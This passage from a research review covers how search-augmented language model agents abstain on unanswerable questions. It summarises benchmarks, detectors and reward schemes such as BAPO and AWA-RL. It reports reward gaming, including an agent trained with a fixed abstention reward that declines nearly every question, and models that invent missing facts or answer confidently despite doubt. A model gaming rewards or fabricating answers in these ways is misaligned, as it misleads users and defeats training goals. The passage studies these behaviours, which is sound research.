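In the experiment so far, the tool's refusals relied on perfect information about which answers were missing. A real tool would have to detect missing answers from its search results. *Search Engines Never Say No* tried a query performance predictor that used 14 statistics of the BM25 scores, such as the top score and the gaps below it. Its threshold allowed it to wrongly refuse at most 5% of the answerable questions in a separate calibration set. The paper also tried a reranker, which scores how well each passage matches the query, and a language model that judged whether each passage could support an answer.

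The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second. A refusal here means at least one during the run.

| Detector | Refusals on unanswerable questions | Refusals on answerable questions | Abstained when unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 15%, 12% |
| Query performance predictor | 16%, 37% | 5%, 7% | 26%, 26% |
| Reranker, strict threshold | 26%, 39% | 4%, 6% | 29%, 32% |
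| Reranker, looser threshold | 46%, 61% | 8%, 11% | 45%, 45% |
| Language model judge | 61%, 71% | 28%, 34% | 54%, 57% |
| Perfect detector | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 91%, 97% |

The predictor therefore missed most of the unanswerable questions. This is much worse than the result Veselý and colleagues got on a nuclear regulator's documents, but their artificial questions were about topics that the documents did not cover at all. Here the filter removed only a few dozen passages from 21 million, so a search could still find much material on related topics.

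The judge caught more cases, but its many false refusals lowered accuracy on answerable questions. On HotpotQA, accuracy on these questions fell from 32% to 24% for Qwen3-32B and from 54% to 45% for Haiku.

The paper argues that for agents that obey refusals, the main limitation is the detector rather than the agent. That fits Qwen3-8B, whose abstention rose steadily with the share of cases the detector caught, but fits Haiku less well. With the query performance predictor, Haiku received at least one refusal on 46% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions and 67% of those in HotpotQA, partly because it searched more often, but its abstention rose by only three points and one point respectively. A single refusal among several ordinary lists of passages seems to have had little effect on it.

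### Questions that have no answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, with and without a search tool, on 1,188 questions, half of which no collection could answer. The unanswerable questions were about unknown facts ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contained a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

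Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost only about 2.5 points on average. Models did worst on questions with a missing detail, abstaining on average 28% of the time without search and 22% with it.

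Searching can discourage abstention partly because of the documents it retrieves. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues used a language model to sort retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated the question had none. Six models abstained on 16–20% of questions when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when all of them indicated there was none. But only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer, presumably because people write far more often about what is known than about what is not.

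Some of this contrast may come from the questions themselves. A page on how tigers reproduce contradicts the question about eggs, but there is probably no page explaining that "Georgia" is ambiguous in the other question. When the researchers added artificial documents that pointed out the problem, average abstention rose by only 3.6 points, though the search tool may have ranked many of them too low for the models to see.

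Telling six of the models in the prompt that they could abstain had a larger effect. It raised their correct abstentions from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. GPT-4o-mini abstained less after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation.

### Flaws hidden in longer questions

A flaw is harder to notice when the agent has to work through several steps to reach it. For example, an agent asked "How many eggs does India's national animal lay each year?" may notice the false premise only after finding out that the animal is the Bengal tiger. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 questions of this type, with two to five steps and a flaw at the start, in the middle or at the end. Ten models answered them with and without search. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason, and asking for a missing detail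 counted as a refusal.

Here are results for five of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Correct refusals without search | Correct refusals with search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 50.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6 | 26.8 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6 | 17.0 | 35.1 | 47.0 |
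| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4 | 16.2 | 26.1 | 54.8 |

The best rate with search was 42.9%, and nine of the ten models did worse with search than without it. Depending on the model, adding search eliminated 20–67% of the correct refusals given without it and turned 4–17% of the other responses into correct refusals.

The limit of eight searches probably exaggerates the fall in correct refusals. The software ended the run when a model used all eight without answering, whereas in the refusing-tool experiment the agent was asked for a final answer at that point. If asked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-27B might have refused more often. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches, and its correct refusals fell by only 3.3 points. Xie, Sun and colleagues also gave the models no instruction to abstain and switched off extended reasoning, so these rates may understate what the models can do.

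All ten models did best on questions with false premises, correctly refusing 17–59% of them, and worst on questions with missing details, correctly refusing only 1–12%. A search can contradict a false premise, but when a detail is missing, an agent can usually guess one that makes the question answerable. Every model also did better when the flaw came at the end of the question. Qwen3.5-397B correctly refused 55% of those questions, compared with about 30% when the flaw came earlier.

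When the models refused, they gave the right reason 85–98% of the time. Xie, Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is committing to a refusal, but that doesn't quite follow, because a model that detects the flaw is more likely to refuse. Among runs that did not exhaust their searches, only 41–60% contained enough evidence of the flaw, either in the search results or in the model's own statements. In many of the other runs, the model may never have detected anything wrong.

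However, agents did not always stop searching when they noticed the flaw. After the evidence appeared, Kimi K2.5 kept searching in 58% of cases and wrote about 10,000 more tokens on average.

### Does training in reasoning make models less willing to abstain?

Training models to give correct answers tends to weaken abstention, and Search-R1's reward is one example. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models without search on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects their training emphasised.

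Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the Tülu 3 models at successive stages of training. Imitating good responses and learning from preferences generally improved abstention, though not on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct responses, made abstention worse. They suggest that such clear-cut rewards teach models to treat uncertain questions as if they had definite answers.

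The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since produced models that abstain more readily, so the result reflects how these models were trained rather than a fixed limit of reasoning models.

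In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that five reasoning models recognise an impossible problem before they answer it. They gave the models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to write "I don't know" if a problem had no solution. In some runs, the models invented the missing facts, such as a delivery charge that the problem never mentioned. In others, they repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. When the researchers interrupted these repetitive runs and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained at least once in more than half of them. Probes on the models' activations could also separate solvable from unsolvable problems, with over 80% accuracy for most models by the end of their reasoning.

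This evidence does not fully support the title's claim that these models "err knowingly". The researchers also asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it was unanswerable. A probe on a half-finished solution may be detecting doubts the model has already written down. The signal was still useful. When Liu and colleagues monitored it and prompted the model to abstain, an 8-billion-parameter model's abstention rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only about one point.

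### Rewarding "I don't know"

If a reward for right answers teaches an agent not to abstain, one remedy is to reward abstention too. But the agent may then learn to say "I don't know" all the time, because that is much easier than solving a hard question.

*BAPO* compared ReSearch, a search agent trained on right answers, with the Qwen model it started from. Both were allowed to say "I don't know". Training raised accuracy from 41% to 51%, but the share of "I don't know" answers fell from about 19% to under 4%. The test had only 80 questions, so this is a drop from 15 such answers to about three.

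During BAPO training, the agent attempts each question eight times. "I don't know" gets a reward of 0.5 if none of the eight attempts is right, and otherwise 0, the same as a wrong answer. If the agent says "I don't know" twice and answers wrongly six times, GRPO gives each "I don't know" an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. The agent therefore learns to abstain on questions it currently cannot answer, even with search.

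Two safeguards limit overuse:

- **Timing.** The bonus is off early in training, while the agent is learning to search, unless "I don't know" falls below 5% of responses. It comes fully into effect once performance on held-out questions stops improving.
- **Variety of answers.** The bonus is off for any question on which the eight attempts give at least four different answers, because the agent may still be exploring.

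BAPO's second safeguard is debatable. It rewards abstention mainly when the agent keeps repeating the same few wrong answers, but widely varying answers are usually a sign that a model doesn't know, and KbPO treats them that way. Removing this safeguard alone made little difference. With both safeguards removed, a 3-billion-parameter agent said "I don't know" on 35% of questions instead of 17%, and its accuracy fell from 44.8% to 37.8%.

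With a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over four datasets, ordinary training gave 51.7% right answers and 48.4% wrong ones. Training with BAPO gave 50.5% right, about 14% "I don't know" and still about 36% wrong. Abstaining on a random 14% of questions would have lowered accuracy by about seven points, but BAPO lowered it by little more than one, so the agent chose fairly well when to abstain. The ordinarily trained agent failed on about 77% of the questions the BAPO agent declined, even with five attempts at each. A similar agent could therefore answer the other 23%.

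Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. Their method, AWA-RL, first measures how often an agent trained without abstention answers each question correctly with search. If that share is *p*, abstaining earns

1 − *p*^γ,

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns 0.04 when *p* is 0.8 and 0.37 when *p* is 0.1. Answering is worth *p* on average, so the agent does better to abstain when *p* + *p*^γ is below 1. That means below about 0.25 with γ at 0.2, and below 0.5 with γ at 1. A further adjustment lowers the reward for abstaining if the agent abstains more than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it if the agent abstains less.

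The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three datasets. Some versions first learned to imitate a stronger model's searches.

| Starting point | Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for search | None | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| Untrained for search | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Untrained for search | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
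| After imitation | None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| After imitation | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| After imitation | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

A fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining should make abstention worthwhile only when the chance of a right answer is below 5%, yet it led the untrained model to abstain on almost every question. GRPO's scaling of rewards probably explains this, as it did for small search penalties. If one attempt in a group abstains and the rest are wrong, the abstention gets as large an advantage as a right answer would. This happens constantly while the model still fails most questions.

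After imitation, the model could already answer many questions, and even a fixed reward worked reasonably well. AWA-RL then led to about as many wrong answers as training with the fixed reward of 0.2, but the share of right answers was four points higher.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data without rewarding abstention. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the model that had learned by imitation abstained on only 1.8% of the test questions, while the one that started untrained abstained on 52%. Exposure to unanswerable questions therefore does not reliably teach an agent when to abstain.
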